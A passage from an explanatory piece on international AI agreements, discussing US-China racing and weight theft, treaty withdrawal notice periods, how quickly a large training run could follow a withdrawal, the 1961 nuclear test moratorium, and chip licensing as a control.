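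But this argument is weaker against warnings and shared testing methods than against a veto, because a country gains little by cheating on an incident channel. Without any agreement, China can do openly whatever it might have done in secret, so a treaty hurts the United States only to the extent that Americans hold back more than China does.

Racing may also help the rival. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If it is, each new American model strengthens China too, and the United States would gain more by securing its laboratories than by training faster. Many people who oppose any foreign veto could support tighter security, and Wiblin expects broad agreement on it in Congress.

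### Leaving an AI agreement

Many security treaties let members leave after three to six months' notice. The treaty still binds the departing state during that time, so inspectors can stay and the other members can try to change its mind or prepare to respond. A notice period of this length makes sense for a country that would need years to build its first bomb.

AI development could move much faster. By the MIRI draft's figures, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, in about twelve days. If the chips were already running in a data centre that serves customers, a state could lawfully spend the notice period preparing its code and data, start training the day the notice expired, and finish within two weeks. Building the data centre first would add several months. Elon Musk's company xAI said that in 2024 it built one for 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis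 in 122 days.

The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows what this could mean for the other side. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and two days later it exploded the first of more than fifty bombs in about two months. It had clearly prepared in advance. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. Preparing to train an AI model would be easier to hide than preparing a test site.

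A longer notice period would help only if inspectors stayed and the departing state kept its promises. The Iran deal instead limited equipment, which slowed any rush to a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise limit how many chips a country may connect for training. But governments would be reluctant to dismantle computers that also run their hospitals and businesses, and a company can rewire a data centre much faster than Iran could have rebuilt its centrifuge halls. Chips that need regular licences would give other members more control over a departing state, if governments could agree on who issues the licences.

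Members that stay would also have to wait out their own notice periods before they could respond. The treaty could avoid this by releasing everyone on the day one member's withdrawal takes effect. That would reduce the advantage of leaving first, but it could let one small country's withdrawal end the agreement. The rule might therefore apply only to withdrawals by the United States or China.

A departing state would also keep what it had learned. The United States can ask a nuclear customer to return a reactor, but nobody can take back knowledge or prove that a country has deleted every copy of a model.

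Governments might find it easier to accept a temporary veto. An agreement on AI training could run for a year or two and then need renewal, much as the methyl bromide exemptions did. But it could lapse when relations are bad, as New START did, with nothing to replace it.
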